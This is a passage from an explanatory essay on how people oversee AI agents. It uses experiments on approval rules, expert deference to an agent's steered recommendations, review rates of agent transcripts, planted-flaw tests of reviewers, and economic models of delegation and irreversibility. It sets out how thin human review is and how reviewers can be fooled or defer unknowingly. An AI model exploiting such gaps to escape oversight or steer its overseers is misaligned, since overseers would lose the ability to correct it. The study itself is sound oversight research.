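The rules gave little protection mainly because most of them left the decision for later. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were asked to approve most overreaching actions, and they approved two thirds of those. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 individually, and "allow" rules had let through only 15. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any required action, yet 23 of the 35 people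 chose "ask". They couldn't have known this in advance, so it was reasonable to keep the choice open. But a discretion limit restricts an AI only if somebody commits to it, and people who choose "ask" still have to judge each action as it comes up, just as they do under approval first.

It isn't clear why people approved more when their own rules had prompted the question. They saw only the actions they had marked "ask", so their approvals are hard to compare with those of the other groups. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

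### Experts and a coin flip

Yan's participants were not experts in what they supervised. When an expert works with an agent, people usually assume that the expert still makes the important decisions and the agent does the legwork, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professionals who specialise in working out cause and effect from data (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*).

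Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, analysing data for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate an advisory programme's effect on farms and recommend whether to expand it or end it. The analysis involved four choices of method, such as which measure of productivity to use, each with two defensible options. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI site, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

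On the four choices of method, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. An expert who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time by luck, so the coin flip decided about 72% of these choices and the experts' own views decided the other 28%. This is close to a direct measurement of real authority. Even among participants who had already taken a side, the agent's lean changed the probability of switching by 53 percentage points.

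Pistillo and colleagues cite the 86% as evidence that formal human authorisation may not guarantee a human decision. The figure covers only the choices of method. On the final recommendation, the agent's lean shifted the result by 17 points, which could be due to chance given how few participants there were (p = 0.069). But the choices of method affect the estimate, which affects the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on method alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. So the experts may have resisted the agent's advice about the conclusion while accepting most of the steps that led to it.

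Most of them did not describe it that way afterwards. They remembered most of their choices correctly, and over half considered the recommendation more their own work than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. An auditor interviewing them would have heard competent reasons but little about the agent's part in them.

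The trial does not show that deferring made anyone's analysis worse, since both options were always defensible. An expert with no strong view loses little by taking a reasonable suggestion. The greater danger is that if thousands of analysts use the same agent, its preferences would push all their work in the same direction.

People also follow misleading AI advice when there is a right answer they could have found themselves. In an experiment described by the University of Bayreuth (2026), people chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider's fees made it the better choice whatever the market did. Among financially capable participants, over 87% chose correctly without advice, but fewer than half did after a misleading recommendation from an AI.

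Advice doesn't always have this influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 450 people entered a lottery with a £97 prize and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody, and neither kind of advice changed what people did. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests this is because people already know a good deal about how generous they want to be, so an AI can offer few facts they lack.

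### How much agent activity people review

At AI companies, people review a far smaller share of activity than the clerk's 4.8%. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's reporting that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 runs of its internal coding agents were escalated for review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, or roughly 100,000 a week, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. People read about 50 of these, or about one in every one to two million.

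These shares are not valid values for *e* in the formula, because they describe safety reviews of work already under way and leave out the employees who set the agents' tasks and approve the results. Anthropic's figure also covers only its most-used internal platform. Reading a small share can be enough if the monitors reliably pick out the worst cases, as when the clerk examines the largest payments. But machines filter and summarise the flagged transcripts before people choose any to read, so the reviewers depend on an AI's shortlist much as the buyer did.

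### Measuring the reviewer with planted mistakes

The *reviewer catch rate*, *h*, is the probability that a reviewer stops a wrong proposal before anyone carries it out. It can't be calculated from ordinary records, because nobody knows how many wrong proposals got through. Pistillo and colleagues recommend planting flaws and counting how many the reviewers catch, both in routine agent work and in the major decisions that a company reserves for people.

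Other industries already test their staff with planted cases. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport staff's X-ray screens while they work. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose contents only the tester knows. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has planted failures in agents' work to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

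To estimate *h*, a manager in the payments office could mix 50 false invoices into a month's work. If the clerk stops 35 of them, the estimate is 0.70, but with only 50 invoices the true rate could plausibly lie between about 57% and 83%. The manager should also count how many good invoices the clerk refuses, because a clerk who refused everything would score 100%. Yan reported both rates for this reason. The group that blocked about 60% of the overreach also let 94% of the required actions go ahead.

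Tests that use planted flaws can mislead if the flaws don't resemble real ones. A manager tends to invent mistakes a person would make, and an AI's mistakes may look different. A more basic problem is that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how much people catch in ordinary work.

Suppose the clerk recognises half the planted invoices as tests, perhaps because the supplier names look made up, and stops all of those. The clerk stops only 40% of the others, the same share as for real mistakes. The test still gives an *h* of 0.70. If an unchecked invoice has an expected loss of €20, as before, the manager would conclude that the clerk had cut this to €6, when the true figure was €12.

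## How human effort responds to the AI's role

The clerk spent all 480 minutes of each day examining payments. Most reviewers can also choose how hard to look, and that choice depends partly on what the AI does.

Economists have long seen motivation as one reason to delegate. A subordinate who expects her boss to overrule her has little reason to research a decision, so the boss may give her the final say to encourage that research. Because an AI doesn't need this motivation, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) ask instead how the AI's role changes the effort of the person working with it, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*.

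### A buyer and an AI look for the same supplier

Their model adapts Aghion and Tirole's. Suppose a company needs a supplier for each new packaging contract, and a buyer and an AI both look for one. The best supplier for the company is worth B to the company and βb to the buyer. The buyer's favourite, perhaps a firm she enjoys dealing with, is worth αB to the company and b to her. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1. The AI's aims always match the company's, so here only the buyer's aims differ from the company's.

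The AI learns what every supplier is worth with probability *E*, at no cost per contract. The buyer learns it with probability *e*, which she chooses, and the effort costs her g(*e*). As in the original model, whoever has authority picks their own favourite if informed and otherwise accepts what the other has found. The company's expected payoff is therefore

*e*αB + (1 − *e*)*E*B if the buyer has authority, and

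*E*B + (1 − *E*)*e*αB if the AI has it.

A buyer with authority gets b if her search succeeds. If it fails, she can still expect *E*βb from the AI's finding, so success is worth (1 − *E*β)b to her. When the AI has authority, her search matters only if the AI has found nothing, so success is worth (1 − *E*)b. She keeps searching until a little more effort would cost her as much as it brings in:

g′(*e*) = (1 − *E*β)b if the buyer has authority, and

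g′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)b if the AI has it.

Whether she or the AI has authority, the buyer searches less as *E* rises, because a better AI leaves less for her search to add. Her effort falls further when the AI has authority, because she can no longer replace its choice with her own after a successful search. If β were 1, she would search equally hard in both cases, because authority motivates her only when she and the company want different things.

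### When a better AI leaves the company worse off

Let α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and B = b = 1, and let the disutility of effort be g(*e*) = *e*²/2, so that g′(*e*) = *e*. The buyer's effort is then 1 − 0.5*E* if she decides and 1 − *E* if the AI does. Substituting these into the payoffs gives 0.9 − 0.45*E* + 0.5*E*² under her authority and 0.9 − 0.8*E* + 0.9*E*² under the AI's.

| *E* | Effort, buyer decides | Effort, AI decides | Company's payoff, buyer decides | Company's payoff, AI decides |
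|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.819 | 0.756 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.725 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.806 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.950 | 1.000 |

An AI that finds the answer half the time should leave the decision to the buyer, even though the AI chooses better for the company when it does find an answer. Giving the AI authority is better only when *E* is above 0.875.

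The payoff is 0.90 without the AI. Under AI authority, it falls to 0.72 near *E* = 0.44 and returns to 0.90 only near *E* = 0.89. Below that point, the company loses more from the buyer's reduced effort than it gains from the AI. Under the buyer's authority, the dip is shallower but lasts until *E* = 0.9. So in this example, the company should do without the AI until *E* reaches about 0.89 and then put it in charge, since letting the buyer decide with the AI's help is never the best of the three options.

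That last result depends on the extreme assumption that the buyer always succeeds when she works alone. If b is 0.6 instead, she succeeds 60% of the time, and the company earns 0.54 without an AI. At *E* = 0.5 it earns 0.68 if she decides and 0.635 if the AI does, so the AI now helps either way. The crossover stays at exactly 0.875, because b scales both effort levels equally. The argument for leaving a person in charge therefore depends less on this assumption than the argument for refusing a better AI does.

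(Athey and colleagues also print a shortcut for comparing the two arrangements under this kind of effort cost. It doesn't follow from their effort conditions, because it turns the ratio of the two efforts upside down. With the cost used here, it would always favour the AI, even at *E* = 0.5.)

### Four types of AI, and what the model leaves out

Athey and colleagues name four types of AI, according to who should have authority and whether the company gains from making the AI better. A *replacement AI* decides, and the company wants it as accurate as possible. An *augmentation AI* informs a person whose effort hardly changes in response. An *unreliable AI* decides, but the company keeps it less accurate than it could be so that people stay alert. An *antagonistic AI* leaves the decision to a person but favors options that person dislikes, which gives her a reason to do her own research.

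Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Athey's example of managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. An unbiased AI might antagonise them into reading every application so that they can argue for their own candidates. The company would get more effort from them, but they would use it to preserve the bias the company wanted to remove.

The case for making an AI worse on purpose depends on timing. In the model, the buyer chooses her effort before she knows what the AI has found. Suppose instead that the AI goes first and reports whether it has an answer. Under AI authority, the buyer then searches only when the AI has failed. Success is worth the full b to her, so she searches as hard as she would alone. With the original numbers and *E* = 0.5, the company earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, compared with 0.925 if the buyer has authority and 0.90 with no AI.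 AI authority is now better at every *E* above 0, and improving the AI never hurts.

This remedy works only if the AI can detect its own failures. This is true in the model, but a real AI can recommend the wrong supplier as confidently as the right one, and the buyer would then not know which contracts needed her attention. The model also leaves out bonuses, although a company could pay the buyer more for good contracts.

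### Do people slacken?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone, which Dell'Acqua could check against scores from an international test of adults. Some recruiters had no AI, and the others got recommendations from an AI they knew to be right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always.

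Recruiters looked less closely when the AI was better. Those with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application and followed its recommendations 53% of the time, while those with the 85% AI spent 19 seconds and followed its recommendations 74% of the time. But recruiters with no AI spent only 20 seconds, so the weaker AI increased effort, whereas in Athey and colleagues' model any AI reduces it.

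The evidence on accuracy is less conclusive. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time alone, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one, and the difference between the last two could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The weaker AI's advantage was clearer only on a score that also counted the recruiters' confidence, and even there it was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls).

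Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same data and would remove the recruiters from a simple prediction like this one rather than try to make them more attentive. On its own, the 85% accurate AI would have beaten both groups of recruiters who had an imperfect AI. Even recruiters whose AI was almost never wrong overruled it so often that their own accuracy was about 85%.

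In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) measured how people's effort changes with the AI's confidence. They paid about 1,500 people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them the probability of each being true as estimated by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certain to be true than when it gave even odds.

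In a second experiment, showing people the AI's estimates reduced their effort by roughly a tenth, but their accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. The effort substitution was far too weak here to justify withholding the AI's information. People's overconfidence in their own judgment was a bigger problem. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true.

### When both judge every case

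Slackening is only one reason why a person with an AI might do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them on systems older than today's generative AI. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the full set gave 370 comparisons. The paper reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance measured in standard deviations.

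Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combinations outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, they did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. The combinations also did worse than the better of the two in tasks that involved choosing between options (−0.27). They did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, though this difference could be chance (+0.19).

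In one team's experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers another explanation: people may treat the AI's advice as fresh evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. In that theory, a person who allowed for the overlap would always improve on the AI's results, but one who doesn't will make them worse once the AI is good enough.

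*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, so the loss might have been limited to early systems. But the same researchers' update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and finds much the same pattern. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work. The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models in it are probably older than those now in use.

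In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, so the losses are mainly evidence about using AI as an adviser. Other ways of combining human and AI judgements may do better. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups of people and AI models diagnosed more than 2,100 written cases more accurately than either did alone, because their errors differed and cancelled out. This approach still requires people to judge every case.

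### Splitting the cases

The main alternative is to give each case to either the person or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. The AI decided the statements it was fairly sure about, and people judged those it gave a probability of roughly 0.4 to 0.7. Human time in the table is the average over all statements, including those that nobody had to read.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
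|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| Split, people don't see the estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Split, people see the estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Having the AI judge the easy statements and people judge the rest was more accurate than having people judge every statement with the AI's help, and it took less than half the time. Seeing the AI's estimates barely helped people with the remaining statements, because estimates near 50% provide little information. Even a statistical rule that optimally combined the human and AI judgements on every statement would have reached only 75.3% accuracy.

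The advantage over the AI alone was small, and it shrinks as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best split would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. Their participants were members of the public with a search engine, though, and people who know things the AI can't access would add more.

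Computer scientists call the automatic version of this split *learning to defer*. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, who included the human expert's decisions in the loss that the system learns to minimise. The system trains on past cases that record both the right answer and the expert's decision. It learns where it and the expert each tend to go wrong, and it hands over a case when the expert's expected loss, including the cost of the expert's time, is lower than its own.

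For example, suppose a wrong payment on a €2,000 invoice loses the whole amount, and the clerk's time costs €20 per invoice.

| Kind of invoice | AI's error rate | Clerk's error rate | Expected loss, AI decides | Expected loss, clerk decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.5% | 0.5% | €10 | €30 |
| New bank details | 4% | 1% | €80 | €40 |
| Possible duplicate | 4% | 5% | €80 | €120 |

Only the invoices with new bank details should go to the clerk. A simpler rule that escalated every case the AI was unsure about would also send the possible duplicates, which the clerk is even worse at judging than the AI. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) compares a simple rule of this kind with a learned one. In its test, three groups of people labelled images, and each group knew only some of the categories. The simple rule picked a group at random whenever the AI's confidence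 was below 50%. The learned rule sent images to better-suited groups, so the people consulted were right much more often.

Deferral also helps with motivation, because the clerk knows that her work will decide the cases she receives. But the training records may describe a clerk who handled every kind of invoice, and the clerk may perform differently once she sees only the awkward ones. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis doesn't cover experts whose behaviour changes or who are unavailable. Agarwal and colleagues similarly criticise earlier work on splitting cases for ignoring how people's beliefs and effort respond to the cases they get.

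Another weakness is that an invoice on which the AI is confidently wrong never reaches the clerk. Agarwal and colleagues reduced this risk by testing GPT-4o on statements with known answers and replacing each raw score with the share of statements with similar scores that were true. A company could do the same with old invoices, but fraudsters change their methods, so it would also need to send the clerk a random sample of the invoices the AI was sure about.

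## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

The company can often wait to decide on an invoice until it knows more, but a rule that sends each invoice to the better judge leaves out that option. Being able to wait matters most when nobody can undo the action, and economists have worked out how to calculate its value.

### What the option to wait is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, described the value of waiting in 1974 by considering whether to develop a piece of wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) restates the problem for two periods. Development is permanent, so building now means the land is developed in both periods. Leaving the land alone lets the owner choose again in the second period, when she will know which choice is better. *Option value* is the amount by which this later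 knowledge raises the expected value of leaving the land alone. It is never negative, because the owner can always ignore what she learns, and it doesn't depend on her disliking risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in a 1994 book. Their example was a firm that could build a factory now or wait a year to see the price of its product. They compared this opportunity to a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a set price. Building uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as a cost of building.

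Suppose the packaging company's AI finds a supplier that offers low prices in return for a three-year exclusive contract. If the supplier is reliable, which has a probability of 0.6, the contract is worth €100,000. Otherwise it costs the company €120,000. In thousands of euros, signing now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12.

That is more than nothing, so on a simple calculation the company should sign. But the supplier has just started serving another customer, whose experience will show within three months whether it is reliable. Suppose the delay would cost a tenth of the gain. The company would then sign only if the supplier proved reliable, and waiting is worth

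0.6 × 90 = 54.

Fisher argues that the environmental and business versions of option value are formally equivalent. The amounts can still differ, because the two versions compare waiting with different alternatives. A company that waited and learned nothing could expect only 54 − 48 = 6. The information adds 48, which is the option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. Dixit and Pindyck compare waiting with the best the company could do if it had to decide today, which is 12, so their measure gives 54 − 12 = 42.

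Now suppose the company can leave a bad contract at a total cost of *c* in today's money, including any harm done before it leaves. Signing now is worth 60 − 0.4*c*, which is more than 54 if *c* is below 15. Or suppose the company can't leave the contract, but the low price is available only this week and waiting would destroy nine tenths of the gain. Waiting is then worth 6, and the company should sign at once even though it can't undo the decision.

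| Share of the gain lost by waiting | Value of waiting | Sign first if leaving a bad contract costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 54 | 15 |
| 25% | 45 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 30 | 75 |
| 80% | 12 | 120 |
| 90% | 6 | any amount |

Up to 80%, doubling the cost of delay doubles the exit cost that the company should tolerate. To decide whether to wait, the company therefore needs to know the cost of delay as well as how hard the action is to reverse.

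### Why only bad news counts

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke argued that a firm should commit now only if the average cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will turn out to be a mistake, multiplied by the cost of that mistake. In the contract example, delay costs 10 in 60% of cases, or 6 on average, while a mistake costs 120 in 40% of cases, or 48 on average, so the company should wait.

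The size of the possible gain does not affect this comparison. Suppose a reliable supplier would make the contract worth €1,000,000 and the delay still cost €10,000. Signing now would be worth €552,000 on average and waiting €594,000. Waiting is still better by €42,000, as before, because the company gets the large gain either way. Economists call this the *bad news principle*, after the version of the paper that Bernanke published in 1983. A larger gain is a reason to hurry only if delay would lose more of it. If waiting cost a tenth of the €1,000,000, the average cost of delay would be €60,000 and the company should sign now.

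Maoz (2004) concludes in *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”* that a regulation trimming only very high profits makes a project less valuable but doesn't change the profit level at which a firm should start it.

### Waiting has to bring information

Bernanke also points out that uncertainty is no reason to wait if it isn't likely to shrink soon. In the contract example, waiting without learning anything is worth 6, half as much as signing now. If a proposal sits in a manager's inbox for three months and she then approves it unread, the delay hurts the company and gives it no new information.

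Waiting can be the better choice even when the information is imperfect. Suppose the other customer's experience gives the right answer only 80% of the time, whether the supplier is reliable or not. Waiting is then worth 33.6, nearly three times as much as signing now. It remains the better choice as long as the answer is right more than about 59% of the time.

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, uses option value to argue that people should lead and AI should support them on tasks with irreversible consequences, such as sentencing a defendant or executing a trade. In Li's view, systems that maximise expected value treat each decision as a one-off calculation and so commit too early. A system that compared only signing with not signing would make this mistake. But the 54 above is an expected value, and an AI that counts waiting as an option can calculate it as well as a person can.

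Irreversibility by itself is a reason to find out more before acting, whether a person or an AI decides. Having a person decide helps if she can learn something the AI can't, or if the AI's aims differ from the company's. Li has other reasons for wanting a person in charge, such as accountability. But the argument from irreversibility leaves out what is lost by waiting, which for a trade can be the entire gain.

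### When better information favours commitment

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that the more a company expects to learn, the less it should commit today if the commitment settles everything that comes after it, as the exclusive contract does. The same is true of a planner who can pave farmland a little at a time but can never turn a road back into a field. The more she will learn before her next decision, the less she should pave now. But the rule can fail when a commitment leaves other choices open. In Epstein's models of a household that saves and a firm that buys equipment, the prospect of better information can either raise or lower irreversible spending today.

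Suppose the company can buy a packaging machine for €30,000, but must order it now and can't resell it. Running the machine for a season costs €100,000 in wages and brings in either €200,000 or nothing, with equal probability, depending on demand. If the company has to hire staff before it knows the demand, the average revenue only covers the wages, so buying the machine loses €30,000 on average. If it will know the demand first, it can hire only when there is work. It then earns €100,000 half the time, which leaves an average profit of €20,000 after paying for the machine. The irreversible purchase is worthwhile in this case because the company will learn the demand before hiring, and it couldn't use that information without the machine.

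Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that Epstein's result makes exceptions look more common than they are. They ask whether better information moves a decision towards the most flexible choice, which isn't always the smallest investment. By this standard, they find the usual rule holds even in a version of Epstein's equipment example, and the real exceptions are special cases of little practical importance. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* adds that the rule holds whenever flexibility makes information more valuable.

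This dispute is partly about definitions, but it also matters in practice. A company preparing to use an AI should ask which choice will let it act on what it learns. Money spent on logging software and a test copy of the payments system also can't be recovered, but a company that avoided spending it to stay uncommitted would learn less over the following months.

### When doing nothing is also irreversible

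In the contract example, a company that doesn't sign loses only the contract. But inaction can also do permanent harm, as when a patient needs a defibrillator. The OECD makes the same point about environmental policy. Damage to nature may be permanent, but the money spent preventing it may also be impossible to recover, for instance when a firm has to buy equipment that has only one use.

Suppose a bank's AI detects a €40,000 payment leaving a customer's account and estimates a 30% probability of fraud. If it lets a fraudulent payment through, the money can't be recovered. If it blocks a genuine one, the customer misses the deadline for buying a house and loses €10,000. The expected loss is €12,000 if the AI lets the payment through and €7,000 if it blocks it. A rule such as "when in doubt, take no irreversible action" can't decide between them, because both options risk an irreversible loss.

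The bank should therefore block the payment if those are its only choices. A better option is to hold the payment for an hour while somebody phones the customer, if the sale can still go through afterwards. Stock exchanges similarly halt trading to allow more time. An AI that can briefly hold a payment, but not refuse it permanently, could act at once while keeping both choices open.

### Authority that is hard to take back

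Giving an AI decision authority can be irreversible even if the AI makes only reversible decisions. Suppose the company is considering handing its whole payments office to the AI and, as before, would gain 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise lose 120. Let *c* be the cost of taking the authority back. This cost is small in the first month because the clerks still work there. Two years later, the clerks may have left, nobody may remember why certain suppliers get paid early, and other software may depend on the AI's output. The company would still have the formal authority to switch the AI off, but it would then have nobody to pay its bills.

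Suppose *c* is 5 if the clerks stay until the company knows how well the AI performs, and 60 if they leave at once. Handing over authority is then worth 58 if they stay, before counting their wages, and 36 if they leave. If the company could learn how well the AI performs just by waiting, waiting would be worth 54, so the company should pay at most 4 to keep the clerks and otherwise wait. If it can learn this only by having the AI do the work, waiting won't help, and keeping the clerks is worth up to 22. The clerks would also need to keep handling some invoices, since people who only watch may lose the skills the company is paying them for.

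The value of keeping the clerks depends on whether the company can learn about the AI without using it. Economists who study how fast a society should adopt AI disagree on the same question.

### How fast to adopt a technology that may do permanent harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, and some of the sectors that have switched will then be unable to go back. Their example is secondary schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

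A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. This becomes more likely over time, because every year without a disaster is evidence that none is coming. In their illustration, the probability that there will ever be a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%. The least dangerous sectors should therefore adopt first and the most dangerous last. Full adoption takes about 40 years if damages are one to five times a sector's output, half of the sectors can't switch back, and the new technology grows by 2.6% a year.

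If growth is 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly in this model because the damage it can do grows with its capabilities. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. When damages are small compared with the technology's output, a better technology should instead spread faster.

In the model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk falls far enough. But their timetable is only an illustration, because they assumed that half of the sectors would be stuck and chose the 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

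They also assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and instead assumes that only use reveals harm. In Gans's model, if the technology is harmful, the probability of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

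Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3, with the second period counting for 90% as much as the first. If there were nothing to learn, society should adopt whenever the probability of harm was below a third. If it can learn by using the technology and can also reverse the decision, it should adopt fully at any probability below about 49%. Above a third it expects to lose in the first period, but what it learns is worth more than the loss. (The threshold printed in Gans's draft has a sign the wrong way round and would allow adoption up to 90%.)

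If adoption is irreversible, learning by use leads optimists to adopt less at first and pessimists to adopt more. With the same numbers and a 30% probability of harm, society should start by adopting in 59% of the economy, whereas without learning it would adopt everywhere. At 36%, it should start with 44%, whereas without learning it would not adopt at all.

The right assumption depends on the kind of harm. Gans notes that laboratory tests can find a system's direct effects but not the effects that arise as people adapt to it. The company could test its payments AI on old invoices to find out how often it misreads an amount, but only live use would show how fraudsters respond to it.

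*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning: a firm scales up a technology that cannot be scaled back, and learns from use and from the passage of time. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is too eager to expand because it escapes some of the harm or takes an outsized share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that performs best in the worst case, across everything the firm might know and however eager it might be. That policy is a speed limit, which caps how far the technology may have spread by each date and which the regulator revises as it learns more.

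The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself with its own information. If the firm goes more slowly, it does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and the regulator benefits from that caution too. Among policies with this guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) takes a similar approach and arrives at a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota on experimentation.

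The company could apply the same idea by raising the AI's payment limit only as fast as the company's own evidence justifies, however confident the AI is. The proof assumes that the agent and the principal agree on what counts as harm and differ only in how much weight they give it, so it doesn't cover an AI that prefers harmful outcomes.

### Piloting before committing

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares a firm's options of deploying an AI system now, running a pilot, or waiting for better models. Deployment earns money at once, but the installed system may benefit only partly from later improvements in AI. A pilot earns nothing by itself but builds skills that make later deployment more profitable, so a polished demonstration that teaches the firm nothing it can reuse has little value. Tewari shows that a pilot is better than waiting when it costs less than it is expected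 to add to the value of the later deployment decision.

In Tewari's main illustration, if the installed system captures a fifth of later improvements, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deployment −0.098. If it captures four fifths, deployment is worth 0.358 and is the best choice. Faster progress can strengthen the case for holding off on deployment. If the firm expects the next models to be a third better than in the main illustration, and the system still captures only a fifth of the improvement, the pilot's value rises to 0.726 and deployment's only to 0.016.

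These values are illustrative rather than estimates, and Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI. In the model, a company running a pilot learns how to use AI but not whether to trust it, which is what it most needs to learn before granting authority.

In the payments office, the value of a pilot depends on how likely it is to expose a bad AI. Suppose the company can learn whether the AI can do the job only by using it, and first hands over a tenth of the work. If this pilot shows for certain whether the AI can do the job, that tenth is worth 1.2 on average. The other nine tenths are worth 48.6, after losing a tenth of their gain to the delay. The total of 49.8 is about four times the 12 from handing over everything at once. But if a tenth of the work gives only a one in ten chance of exposing a bad AI, as in Gans's model, starting with the pilot is worth about 10.9, slightly less than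 handing over everything at once.

A short pilot will reveal frequent faults but can easily miss rare ones. In a pilot of 1,000 invoices, an AI that gets one invoice in 100 wrong will almost certainly make a mistake that the company can find. An AI that makes a ruinous mistake once in 10,000 invoices has about a 90% chance of finishing the same pilot without one. The company therefore needs a limit on how much the AI can pay out at once, however well the pilot goes.

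## How to tell whether an action can be undone

Whether the packaging company should sign the exclusive contract at once depended partly on *c*, the cost of leaving it. The example assumed a figure for *c*, but in practice somebody has to work it out from the action, the means of recovery, the time that has passed and who has seen the result.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of an AI that puts an item in an online shopping cart and then places the order. Undoing the order means getting the item back in the cart, so the AI has to cancel the order, search for the item and add it again. Each step costs 1 unit, for a total of 3. Once the seller has shipped the item, the AI has to return it instead of cancelling the order. The return costs 10 units, which raises the total to 12.

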